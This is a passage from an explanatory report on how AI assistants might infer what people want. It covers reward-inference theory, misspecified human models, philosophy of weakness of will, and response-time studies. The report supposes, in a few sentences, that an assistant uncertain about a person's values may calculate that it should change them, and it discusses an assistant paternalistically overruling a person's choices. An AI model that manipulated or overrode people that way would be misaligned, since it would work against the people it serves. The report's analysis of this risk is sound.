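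One source is shared judgment. Nearly everyone would say the man means to get up, and an assistant could adopt that as a rule. The rule adds information that his behaviour doesn't contain, but it depends on the judges as well as on him. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. People also agree less in harder cases, such as that of the fictional diner in the previous section.

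He could also tell the assistant what he wants. If he says on Sunday that he wants to be up by seven, it can count Monday's snooze as a mistake. Formally, his statement is also behaviour, and there is a planner that would make him say it whatever he wanted. To take him at his word, the assistant has to assume that he is sincere and knows his own wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann are wary of relying on people's assessments of their own rationality, because these change with how the question is phrased. But trusting his statement assumes much less than deciding for him what he wants, and he can object if the assistant gets it wrong.

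Regret, in the everyday sense, is more specific because it picks out particular choices as mistakes. It also favours the later self's judgement. At nine o'clock the man no longer has to leave a warm bed, so he may underrate how hard that would have been. Someone who got up at five to run may regret it by noon. People also regret sensible choices that turned out badly. An observer that treats regret as a sign of error assumes that people judge better afterwards and can tell a bad decision from bad luck.

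Language models trained on human text are a convenient way to apply shared judgment. Armstrong and Mindermann compare judging rationality to social skill, which feels easy to people but is very hard to program. A language model doesn't need it programmed, because the training text is full of people describing one another as tempted, lazy or misinformed. Horter and her co-authors relied on something like this when they used a second model to decide which human judgments looked biased. But text is human behaviour too, so the theorem still applies to it. The model can separate wants from mistakes only because the writers had already done so, and it probably reflects the assumptions of whichever cultures write the most. It also has little information about this particular man, so its answer may be a good first guess, but he should be able to correct it.

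Armstrong and Mindermann also consider looking inside the person's head. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if he has the two missing tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and be judging his hand from the cards. Or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win, and be judging his hand from his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call. An observer who could follow her reasoning would see whether she called expecting to win or to lose. But the observer would have to assume what each step in her brain stood for, and would need far more intrusive access than asking her a question.

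The same assumptions determine whether someone has been helped or manipulated. Suppose an app makes snoozing more pleasant, and the man starts sleeping until ten. He may have come to value sleep more, or the app may have overridden a wish he still has, and his behaviour is consistent with both. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant unsure which is true may calculate that it should change him, even if it assigns a low probability to his truly wanting the new aim. This can happen if the new aim is very easy to satisfy and pursuing it barely sets back his old ones.

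### What remains ambiguous when the bias is known

The example of the two gym members in the previous section showed that a woman's reward function can be ambiguous even when the observer knows her bias exactly. Skalse and Abate work out how much ambiguity remains if the observer also has unlimited data and knows what each of her actions leads to. Their analysis covers tasks that always end and have a finite number of situations.

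Under noisy rationality, her behaviour in each situation shows how much more she values one action than another at that moment. Her behaviour would not change if every available action became more valuable by the same amount. With exponential discounting, these added amounts cancel out over a whole plan, so all the reward functions that fit her behaviour give the same differences in value between plans, as long as the observer evaluates the plans with her discount rate.

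The problem arises when the observer uses a different discount function. As with the gym members, another reward function then explains her behaviour equally well but leads to different behaviour in someone with the other discount function. Skalse and Abate's proof covers both naive and sophisticated planners, but it requires the two people to differ in how much they discount a reward one step away. An assistant needs this comparison to work out what she would choose if she were more patient, so the ambiguity affects its answer.

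### How much a slightly wrong model matters

Nobody has an exact model of a person. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model is good enough, and got one discouraging result and one encouraging one.

Hong and colleagues show a discouraging result for actions that vary continuously, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, but whose true reward function is very far from the one the observer infers. This person has a strong bias towards exactly the actions the observer saw, and almost none elsewhere. In their example, someone choosing a number between 0 and 1 prefers low numbers, but picks 1 because she greatly overrates a tiny region around it. An observer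 who sees only that choice concludes that she likes high numbers. They consider such a person unlikely to exist, since the bias has to match the data so closely.

Under certain conditions, the average squared error in the inferred reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this limit. One condition is that a single reward function fits the person's behaviour best. Another, strong log-concavity, means roughly that as an outcome becomes more rewarding, an action that has become less likely never becomes more likely again. People who manage their own temptations may break this condition. Someone who doesn't care for alcohol may go to the pub for the company, someone who likes it a lot may stay away to avoid drinking, and someone who likes it even more may go to drink.

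For short-sightedness, the limit can also be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound the mismatch between the model's predictions and the person's behaviour by

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount rates, and 0 would be a perfect match. With five actions, rewards of up to 4, and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to about 670, which is far too large to guarantee anything useful.

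The experiments were more reassuring than the formula. In simulated grids and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game and trained a program to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their model from near-perfect play towards the imitated human play, it got better at inferring where the players were trying to land. But everyone wanted to reach the landing pad, so the experiment tested errors of skill and not mixed feelings about the goal.

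Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, dispute the optimistic reading. They object that behaviour rarely singles out one reward function, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions. Doubling every reward can change the numbers a lot without changing how plans rank, while two functions with tiny numbers can be close together and still rank all plans in opposite orders. Their own measure runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all plans identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. On this measure, any error in the discount rate or in what the person's actions lead to, however small, can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 or more from the true one.

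Suppose a woman is deciding whether to hire a bicycle by paying a deposit today that she gets back tomorrow. From how often she hires one, an observer infers that the whole deal is worth 1 to her. The observer assumes that tomorrow's rewards count for 0.90 of today's, but for her they count for 0.89. One reward function that fits her behaviour under this assumption makes paying the deposit worth −1,000 and getting it back worth 1,112.2, because −1,000 + 0.90 × 1,112.2 is about 1. With the correct figure of 0.89, the same rewards make the deal worth about −10, so an assistant using them would tell her not to hire the bicycle.

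An observer could rule out such huge, cancelling rewards, but only by assuming something about what people can want. Skalse and Abate accept that these restrictions might avoid some of their results, provided the restricted set still contains the true reward function. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer had to infer a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, which left no room for rewards that cancel. Skalse and Abate allow any reward for any action in any situation. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. A person's values are surely more complicated than the position of a landing pad, but they aren't completely arbitrary. Neither paper shows how much error to expect between those extremes.

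Some wrong assumptions about how a person chooses matter much less than others. An observer that assumes the wrong noise level for a noisily rational person still ranks her options correctly, as in the smoker example. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that assuming noisy rationality is substantially safer than assuming perfect rationality, which tolerates no error. Neither assumption is robust to a wrong discount rate.

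Misjudging which options a person really had can be especially harmful. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product in the flashy package because she has no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers with confidence the opposite of what someone wants. The woman at the donation page may be in a similar position if she can't find out where her money would go. In one of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because a larger one is too far away for her to take into account. An observer that assumes she is noisily rational concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to her as the distant one.

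### What more observation can settle

Repeating the same observation reduces sampling error, so after a hundred mornings an observer knows fairly accurately how often the man presses snooze. Seeing him in different situations distinguishes between sets of wants that would lead to the same action on an ordinary morning. If he gets up at once for a flight but not for a run, the observer learns something that a hundred more ordinary mornings wouldn't have shown. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and others with showing that combining several environments narrows down the reward function, if the observer has the right model of how people choose. The observer may still not know whether the man's rewards are 1 and 2 or 10 and 20, but the man prefers the same option either way.

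More observation can expose a model that predicts badly, but not one that fits the behaviour while misdescribing how the person chooses. Skalse and Abate doubt that anyone will ever have a model of human behaviour free of such errors, since building a complete one would mean answering many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology. Even after watching the man in every kind of situation, an observer can't tell whether he gets up for flights because he wants to travel or because he is bad at staying in bed, unless it already assumes something about how his wants lead to his actions.

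## Weakness of will and which choice speaks for the person

An observer has to assume something about how people go wrong before calling any choice a mistake. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what happens when someone does what she thinks she shouldn't, and economists have argued more recently about which of her conflicting choices should count. Their answers could each supply that assumption, but some would lead an observer to help the same person in opposite ways.

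### Acting against one's better judgment

Plato's Socrates denied that weakness of will occurs. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he claims that people never continue on one course while believing a better one is open to them. If he was right, the woman who closes the donation page must think, at least at that moment, that closing it is best, and an observer can infer her judgment directly from her behaviour.

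Donald Davidson's 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" takes the opposite view and sets three conditions for weakness of will: the person acts intentionally, believes she could do something else, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. Most of the explanations for the three closed pages don't meet these conditions. A mother who gets up for a crying child thinks the child matters more just then, and a donor with doubts hasn't judged that giving would be better. A "better judgment" needn't be wise or virtuous. One of Davidson's examples is a man who decides not to brush his teeth and then brushes them anyway.

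Li (2014) explains in *Davidson on Actions* that Davidson still tried to keep some link between judging and acting by separating two judgments. The donor's all-things-considered judgment is conditional: in light of all her reasons, giving is better. Her all-out judgment is unconditional, and she acts on it. If she is weak-willed, she bases it on some narrower reason, such as wanting to keep the $50. Her behaviour then reveals only the all-out judgment, and the observer has to learn the conditional one from what she says or plans. According to Tenenbaum, many philosophers reject this account, and some think that people can act against even their all-out judgments. If they are right, behaviour wouldn't reliably reveal either judgment.

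Harry Frankfurt looked instead at what people want to want. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire. In a passage in Pomona College course notes, Frankfurt writes that this addict may say he is moved by "a force other than his own". A person Frankfurt calls a wanton may have the same conflicting desires but not care which one he acts on. Two people with equally strong desires to give and to keep the money could therefore close the donation page on the same three evenings, even though only one of them wanted to act on the desire to give. To tell them apart, an observer could look for attempts to strengthen one desire against the other, such as seeking medical help, which Harsanyi took as a sign that an addict really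 wants to quit.

Richard Holton thinks philosophers have treated two failings as one. In *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, he uses "akrasia" for acting against one's judgment and "weakness of will" for abandoning a resolution without good reason. A smoker who thinks he should quit, but has never resolved to, is akratic but not weak-willed. On this account, the observer needs to know whether the woman had resolved to give before Monday, and whether she learned anything afterwards that justified reconsidering.

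Holton's account also complicates simply asking her. People whose behaviour conflicts with their judgment often resolve the conflict by changing the judgment, so a woman who is tempted to keep her $50 may sincerely say that she no longer thinks she should give it. Asking may also do harm. According to moral psychology notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it is irrational to reconsider a resolution, decide to drop it and then keep it anyway, but it can be perfectly rational never to reconsider it. A helper who asks "Are you sure?" at nine in the evening prompts her to reconsider a resolution that she may have had good reason to leave alone.

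### Huckleberry Finn

These accounts rely on what a person judges, what she wants to want, or what she has resolved. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn seems to act better than he judges. Huck, a boy from Missouri, is helping his friend Jim escape from slavery. He has never questioned the local view that this is theft, so he decides to turn Jim in and sets off by canoe to do it. When two slave-hunters ask whether the man on his raft is black or white, he can't get the words out, so he says "white" and then accuses himself of lacking "the spunk of a rabbit".

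By Davidson's definition, Huck's lie is weak-willed if he still believes that he ought to turn Jim in. Frankfurt's account leads to the same conclusion, because Huck wants his conscience to win and tries to "brace up". Neither philosopher claims that a person's better judgment or higher-order wish must be morally good. But an observer who used either account to decide which side of Huck to help would have helped him send Jim back. Holton finds weakness of will twice in the story, because Huck had earlier promised Jim not to tell. Holding Huck to a resolution would therefore protect Jim only if the observer chose that promise over the later decision to turn him in.

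Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, reads the episode as a victory of sympathy over a bad morality. All of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. Miss Watson, who owns Jim, has never harmed Huck, and he thinks he is robbing her. Against these reasons he has only a sick feeling. Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies, but he refuses to give sympathy a "blank cheque". When a sick child clings to his mother and screams at the doctor, she feels moved by pity to send the doctor away, and it may be wrong for her to give in. So an observer can't reverse the usual rule and always trust the act over the judgment.

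Bennett's more dramatic example of the same danger is Heinrich Himmler, who he thinks felt sympathy for his victims and overrode it on principle. Holton finds no evidence that Himmler felt any sympathy for them. In the speech that Bennett quotes, Himmler said that decency was owed only to people "of our own blood".

Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, gives Huck more credit than Bennett does. Huck has spent weeks with Jim, talked with him and even apologised to him, and has come to see him as a person without ever forming that thought. If this stops him from betraying Jim, he acts for a good moral reason that he doesn't recognise as one. Arpaly calls such cases inverse akrasia, and describes Huck as "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". A more ordinary example is the student who waves a copy of *Atlas Shrugged*, preaches selfishness, and then loses sleep helping his classmates. An observer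 who relied on what he says he values would misjudge him.

But the act alone isn't enough for Arpaly either. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one from compassion and the other because an accountant advised it, and their donation records would look identical. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, propose that an act speaks for a person to the extent that its motives are deep and fit with the rest of her. Huck's lie fits his long friendship with Jim. This test is plausible, but it requires the most observation, because the observer has to know a great deal about the rest of someone's life to interpret three evenings of it.

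Holton doubts that Huck is akratic. When Twain read the episode aloud on a world tour in the 1890s, he added a line in which Huck "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". If Huck can't tell, he no longer has a judgment to act against. Arpaly has answered that her argument doesn't depend on what Twain meant, as long as someone could do right while judging it wrong. Holton accepts that someone could, but expects such people to be rare, because most of us like to think well of ourselves and will notice a good motive if we have one. If Holton is right, a person who holds a value she doesn't officially accept will usually feel torn and be able to say so. An observer should therefore want unusually good evidence before attributing to her a value she flatly denies.

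### Discarding choices made under misleading conditions

Economists face the same problem when they use people's choices to judge what is good for them. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to do this without a theory of the desires behind the choices. Their basic rule ranks x above y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If she gives money away when she is at work in the morning but keeps it when she is at home in the evening, the rule ranks neither option above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel advise living with the ambiguity. They prove that no rule can rank more options than this one without sometimes overruling her choices.

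The rule does not settle the cases that matter here. When someone's preference reverses as a reward gets closer, as Alice's does at the doughnut shop, some people would trust her earlier choice because she made it away from temptation. Others would trust the later one because they think she can properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of her and is too intellectual about it beforehand. Bernheim and Rangel write that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy".

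She can't settle the matter by choosing on Sunday which of her choices should count, because she would be making that choice in advance too, so it can't show whether choices made in advance deserve more trust. A further choice about that choice would raise the same question. This weakens a common argument for precommitment, the practice of restricting one's own later options. A woman who sets up an automatic donation on Sunday has shown what she wants on Sunday and how much she wants it, but not that her view on Sunday is the right one.

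Bernheim and Rangel therefore look for evidence from outside her choices. They would discard any choice that someone made while misperceiving her options, whether because she wasn't paying attention, forgot something, or predicted the consequences wrongly. Their clearest example is the American visitor to Britain who looks left, steps into the road and gets hit by a car coming from the right, which nobody takes as evidence that he wanted to be hit. For addiction, they cite evidence from neuroscience that repeated use damages the brain's ability to predict rewards when it meets cues associated with the drug. Because of this evidence, they would ignore choices made in the presence of those cues and rely on others, including some precommitments.

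Simpler evidence can be enough. If the woman thought the charity wanted $50 every month, when it was asking for a single gift, asking her what she understood would reveal the error. Her closing the page would then be weak evidence of whether she wanted to make the single gift. If she understood everything and closed the page anyway, the method has much less evidence to use. Bernheim and Rangel locate mistakes in how someone understands her options, not in what she chooses given that understanding. In a footnote they add impairments that stop people from doing what they want to do, but they say little about how to recognise one. They are therefore least able to identify clear-eyed akrasia, the case that most interested Davidson.

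### The objection to an inner rational self

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to the project of removing errors from people's choices to find out what they really prefer. They argue that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists describe the shell's faults in detail but never explain how the agent inside reasons, or why its preferences would be consistent.

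They mainly criticize an idea they find in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, that a person's real preferences are those she would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. They imagine Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake when a cafeteria puts it at the front of the counter. They give him Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and ask whether the position of the cake would stop affecting him. There is no obvious reason why it would, since he may know everything about cream cakes and simply want one more strongly when he sees it.

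Two experiments strengthen the objection. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but the results don't show which price is the mistake. In the other, office workers picked a snack to eat a week later and were more likely to choose something unhealthy if they picked in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. Both groups chose a week ahead, so distance from a reward doesn't guarantee a neutral view of it. The workers who had just eaten may have cared too little about hunger, or the hungry ones too much.

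Bernheim and Rangel have a fairly good reply. They rely on choices the person actually made, not on guesses about what an ideal version of her would choose, and they leave any remaining conflict between those choices unresolved. To discard the pedestrian's step into the road, they need to know only that he didn't see the car. Infante and colleagues accept some cases of this kind themselves. They think it reasonable to call it a mistake when a customer faces complicated energy tariffs for the same product and picks a more expensive one, because anyone can check which is cheaper. The objection is stronger when someone calls a choice impaired merely because it was impulsive, with no independent fact that the person got wrong.

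*The econ within or the econ above* offers another reply, that economists can do without an inner agent if they understand rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes rather than as a flawless process of reasoning. This seems right but incomplete, because there is usually more than one way to become coherent. For example, Huck could turn Jim in, or he could stop believing that he should.

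A helper can't always avoid the problem by staying neutral, either. Sunstein and Thaler point out that a cafeteria has to put the cake somewhere. Similarly, a donation form must either save what the woman typed or discard it, and each design makes one of her choices easier. The designer can still admit to having made that decision, without claiming to have discovered what she wanted all along.

### Four readings of a reversal

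The woman's behaviour at the donation page could be a lapse, in which she still thinks she should give but doesn't. She could have changed her mind and now think she shouldn't. She could be ambivalent, which here means she hasn't reached a settled view. Or two of her values could conflict. For example, she may be quite sure that the charity deserves $50 and equally sure that her sister, who is behind on the rent, needs it. Sebo (2014) argues in *Multiplicity self narrative and akrasia* that a person can hold two best judgments at once, as when someone sees a decision both as a worker and as a member of a family. Sebo still counts acting on the less comprehensive judgment as akrasia, so for him a lapse can also express something the person values.

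Each reading leads one to expect something different from her:

| Evidence | Lapse | Change of mind | Ambivalence | Conflict of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later regret | Wishes she had given | Has little or none | Has doubts whatever she did | Is sorry for the charity but stands by her choice |
| Precommitment | Welcomes an automatic gift | Refuses one | Puts off deciding | May agree to split the money |
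| Repetition | Stops short in the same tempting conditions | Stops opening the page | Goes back and forth | Gives when her sister is all right |
| Her own explanation | Says she meant to give | Gives a reason against it | Says she isn't sure | Names both claims on the money |

The three evenings are some evidence against a change of mind, since a woman who had decided against the charity on Monday would have little reason to open its page on Tuesday. They help much less in choosing between the other interpretations. The observer might learn more from an evening when her sister had paid the rent.

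Some people feel regret whichever way they choose. After lying to save Jim, Huck feels "bad and low", then reckons he would have felt just as bad if he had turned him in. In Twain's version for the tour, Huck complains that his conscience would have kept him awake for a week either way. An observer who saw only his regret after the lie would have concluded that lying was a mistake. Regret is informative only when compared with how the person feels, or would feel, after choosing the other way.

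Her own explanation is probably the most useful evidence, if she gives details. "I was weak" could mean that she acted against her judgment or that she dropped a resolution. The experiments in *What in the world is weakness of will?* suggest that ordinary speakers don't consistently follow either definition, and that several factors affect when they use the phrase. "I thought it was $50 a month" is much more informative, and an observer can check it against the page.

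Argument alone can settle some of these questions. One coherent counterexample is enough to show that a person's considered judgment doesn't always express her best values, and Bernheim and Rangel's reasoning about choices between choices needs no data. But argument can't establish how many abandoned donations are lapses, or how often people who feel torn are responding to something they value. Holton makes a similar point about fiction, which can show that a strange kind of mind is possible but gives a moral psychologist little evidence of how people typically behave.

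### The two errors

An observer can mistake a temptation for a value, like someone who sees an addict take a drug every day and responds by supplying more of it. Media platforms that learn from clicks may make this mistake on a large scale. The opposite mistake is to treat a value as a temptation. If the woman keeps her $50 for her sister's rent and an assistant reminds her to be generous, it is working against something she cares about while trying to help her.

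The second error is paternalism, which can be hard to recognise because the helper claims to be following the person's own wishes. Infante and colleagues contrast it with the more open paternalism of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate without pretending that the child secretly wants less. Telling an adult that she made a mistake by her own standards seems more respectful, but it may still overrule her. She may also find it harder to object, because a helper who is convinced that she is giving in to temptation can take her protests as further proof. Bernheim and Rangel allow others to substitute their judgment when nearly all of someone's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia or very young children, and three closed web pages are far from enough to show that.

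An observer who requires more evidence before calling a choice a lapse will pester fewer people who meant what they did, but will leave more people alone with temptations they would have liked help with. The right balance between these errors varies from case to case, depending on how much harm each would do and how easily the person can undo it. The charity's donation page could offer an automatic gift that she can set up on Sunday and cancel with one click on Wednesday. The offer would help her if she has been lapsing, and she can ignore it if she would rather pay her sister's rent.

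## Laboratory evidence on pauses and inconsistent answers

The woman at the donation page waited a while before closing it on each of the three evenings. So far this report has treated only the closing as evidence, but the wait might be informative too. Psychologists have long found that people tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when they like two options about equally. AI researchers would like to use this to learn preferences from fewer choices, since software can time a choice without asking the person anything extra. Laboratory results support the idea when an observer has many timed choices, but they give little support for inferring a preference from a single pause.

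### The drift-diffusion model

Nearly all of this research relies on the drift-diffusion model, which describes a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. A running total starts at zero and fluctuates randomly while drifting steadily towards the better option. The person picks the first option if the total reaches an upper barrier, a, and the second if it reaches a lower barrier, −a. The drift, x, is the difference between what the two options are worth to her. The value of a measures her caution, because a larger a makes her gather more evidence before she chooses.

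Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give formulas for how often she picks the first option and how long she takes on average:

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2ax))

E[t] = (a/x) × tanh(ax)

Here t is her decision time, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 towards 1 as ax grows. If the two options are worth exactly the same to her, her mean time is a². The first formula is noisy rationality again, with 2a in place of α, so a more cautious person makes fewer slips. If c is +1 when she picks the first option and −1 when she picks the second, its average is tanh(ax). Dividing that by the mean time gives

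E[c] / E[t] = x/a

Quick, consistent choices therefore indicate a preference that is strong relative to her caution. With a = 1, the formulas give these values:

| Strength of preference (x) | Picks the better option | Mean decision time | Information in the choice alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no better option) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 0.01 |

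The last column shows how much information one choice gives an observer about x. If each choice gives half as much information, the observer needs twice as many choices to estimate x with the same precision. When the observer also times the choice and knows a, the information equals the mean decision time.

Someone with x = 2 and someone with x = 3 both pick the better option almost every time, so their choices look nearly the same. But the second person takes about two-thirds as long to decide. To reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the correct x, an observer would typically need 150 to 280 choices without decision times and only 12 to 18 with them, provided the model is exactly right. Li, Zhang and their co-authors give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The speed of a skip might show whether the customer was mildly uninterested or strongly disliked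 the product, which the skip alone doesn't show.

At x = 0, however, timing adds nothing. Response times are most useful for choices that someone makes quickly and almost always the same way, and least useful for the ones she hesitates over.

### Why one pause is ambiguous

A long pause can come from near-indifference or from caution. If a is a person's caution and x is the strength of their preference, someone with a = 1 and x = 0.25 has a mean decision time of 0.98, and someone with a = 2 and x = 2 has a mean of 1.00. The first person barely prefers one option and picks it 62% of the time, while the second strongly prefers it and picks it more than 99.9% of the time. An observer who sees each of them pause once, for about the same time, can't tell which person has the stronger preference.

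Repeated observations help distinguish caution from near-indifference. If the woman at the donation page only slightly preferred to keep her money, like the first person, she would have about a 24% chance of closing the page three times in a row. If she were cautious but strongly preferred to keep it, she would almost certainly close it every time. Three closings therefore favour caution over near-indifference by about 4 to 1. This again assumes that the evenings are independent, which is doubtful.

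People do differ this much in caution. Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted the model to 42 people who chose between gambles over food, and their barriers ranged from about 0.7 to 2.5. According to the formulas, the least cautious person would take about half a second to choose between two equally good gambles, and the most cautious about six seconds. Even with a strong preference (x = 2), the most cautious person would take 1.2 seconds, longer than the least cautious person would take with no preference.

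The length of a pause also doesn't show which way someone leans. In this model, decision time depends on the size of x but not on its sign, and for any given x it is independent of the option the person picks. A woman who wants to give would pause over a donation page for as long, on average, as one who equally strongly wants not to, so measuring the pause would not change the earlier odds of about 20 to 1 that the woman doesn't want to give.

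The drift also reflects only the difference in value between the two options, so it is small both when neither matters to her and when both matter a great deal and to a similar degree. If she can't decide between the charity and her sister's rent, her hesitation may look the same as hesitation between two brands of soap.

### What response times add to a record of choices

An observer who sees only a person's choices can get her average preference wrong when her preferences vary from day to day. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee by 1 point on six days out of ten, and prefers coffee by 5 points on the other four. She picks tea 60% of the time, yet coffee is worth 1.4 points more to her on average. Seeing more choices would only make the observer surer that she prefers tea. To avoid this mistake, economists usually assume that the variation has a particular shape, but they can't check that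 assumption from the choices.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can replace that assumption, provided people choose faster when their preference is stronger. For every possible deadline, the observer compares how often she chooses each drink by then. An early deadline captures only her strongest preferences, and later ones add weaker ones. If tea is ahead at every deadline, then preferences of any given strength or more favour tea at least as often as coffee, so tea has the higher average value, whatever the shape of the variation. In the example, coffee leads at first because she chooses it quickly, and tea overtakes it later. The test is then inconclusive, which is better than wrongly concluding from her choices alone that she values tea more.

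With stronger assumptions, such as variation that is symmetric around the average, an observer can also predict choices between things the person has never compared. The data that accompany the paper can be used to test such predictions. Thirty-one people said whether they preferred each of 17 snacks to a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack, and later chose between pairs of snacks. The economist John Clithero fitted a drift-diffusion model to the first set of choices and reported that including response times improved predictions of the later choices.

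Response times still don't show which choices are mistakes. These methods recover the average of whatever drove the choices, including temptation, so a smoker who lights up without hesitating would seem to strongly prefer smoking. An observer who already believes that impulsive choices are less trustworthy might want to give fast choices less weight, but these methods treat them as evidence of a stronger preference.

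### Results with simulated times

Several of the most impressive results come from simulated response times. Li, Zhang and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each participant in three datasets of real people's choices, then used the fitted models to generate new choices and response times. They tested how well a program could find each simulated person's favourite option within a limited total time. Programs that used response times made fewer errors than programs that used only choices. Fitting the models to real data made the simulated people realistic in their tastes and caution, but they all followed the drift-diffusion model by construction.

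In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) analyze in theory how much response times improve estimates of preferences. When an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, the error of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the weights. Adding response times makes the error grow much more slowly. Their method needs an estimate of how long people take over each comparison, but small errors in that estimate are designed to have an even smaller effect on the inferred preferences. They tested the method on a public collection of AI-generated images, but took the preferences from an existing scoring program and simulated both the choices and the response times with a drift-diffusion model.

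*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) relies much less on the exact relation between time and preference. The method sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a model to give the faster ones larger differences in value. It never compares one person's times with another's, so a slow reader doesn't look indifferent. With simulated people of varying speeds, it matched the standard approach using 61 to 83% as much data. Shuffling the times made it perform considerably worse, which confirms that the times provided useful information, though the simulation had built that information into them.

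### Results with recorded times

The same method failed when Kaufmann and colleagues applied it to real response times from a public dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers written by language models. They found that the times were not a useful signal of how strongly the workers preferred one answer. One possible reason is that the recorded times also included rating the strength of each preference, judging the answers in several categories and justifying the choices.

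Agreement between workers was more useful than their speed. Four workers judged each pair of answers, and when the method used their agreement instead of speed, the trained model scored 3 percentage points higher on a separate benchmark than one trained in the standard way. Using the workers' own labels, "slight" or "clear", raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But agreement shows how clear-cut a comparison is for people in general, so it can't replace a signal about what one particular person wants.

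Recorded times did help in simpler tasks. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, examine groups whose members want different things. The problem resembles the tea drinker's, except that six people mildly prefer one option and four others strongly prefer the other. Their method uses the time each choice took to calculate its weight, so that the weighted choices average to the group's mean preference. They prove that this works even if each person makes only one choice and the choices are anonymous. The proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious, which the fitted barriers above make doubtful.

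The method was tested on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller payment at once and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The aim was to estimate how the group, on average, traded off money against waiting. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that also used response times had a similarity of 0.998 to the target, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with about 0.993 or 0.994 for choices alone. Both estimates were very close to the target, which itself came from models of each participant's choices. Using response times this way is not very intrusive, since it needs no names or history. But it estimates only a group's average preferences, so an assistant could not use it to learn what one person wants.

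Sun, Xu and Wei (2026, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*) trained a small language model on data from most of the 42 people who had chosen between food gambles, then gave it a few examples from each of the rest. With 16 examples, it correctly predicted 70.5% of their other choices when the examples included response times, and 63.1% when they did not. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%. Response times helped less for people similar to those in the training data, and in a simulation, including them made predictions for such people worse.

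These gains are useful, but participants had already rated every food on a scale from −10 to 10, and the program used those ratings to describe the gambles. It therefore combined what people said, what they chose and how long they took. Sun and colleagues warn that response times may be hard to measure reliably outside the laboratory.

### Slow answers with other causes

A recorded response time includes the time it takes to read the question and press a key, as well as the time it takes to decide. In the fitted models of the food gamblers, this overhead ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 seconds, while the difference in decision time between x = 2 and x = 3 for someone with a = 1 is about 0.15 seconds. Li, Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring the overhead did little harm, but their simulated people each had the same overhead on every question. Sawarni and colleagues point out that with text, the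 overhead may depend on what the person is reading. If the woman reads the charity's whole appeal on Monday and skips it on Tuesday, she'll answer faster on Tuesday even if she feels the same about giving.

Difficulty causes a similar problem. Someone who badly wants the cheaper of two energy tariffs may take several minutes to work out which one it is. Her slowness comes from the difficulty of comparing the tariffs and has little to do with how much she wants to save money. Tiredness is harder to allow for, because a tired person may think more slowly, or may settle for less evidence and answer sooner.

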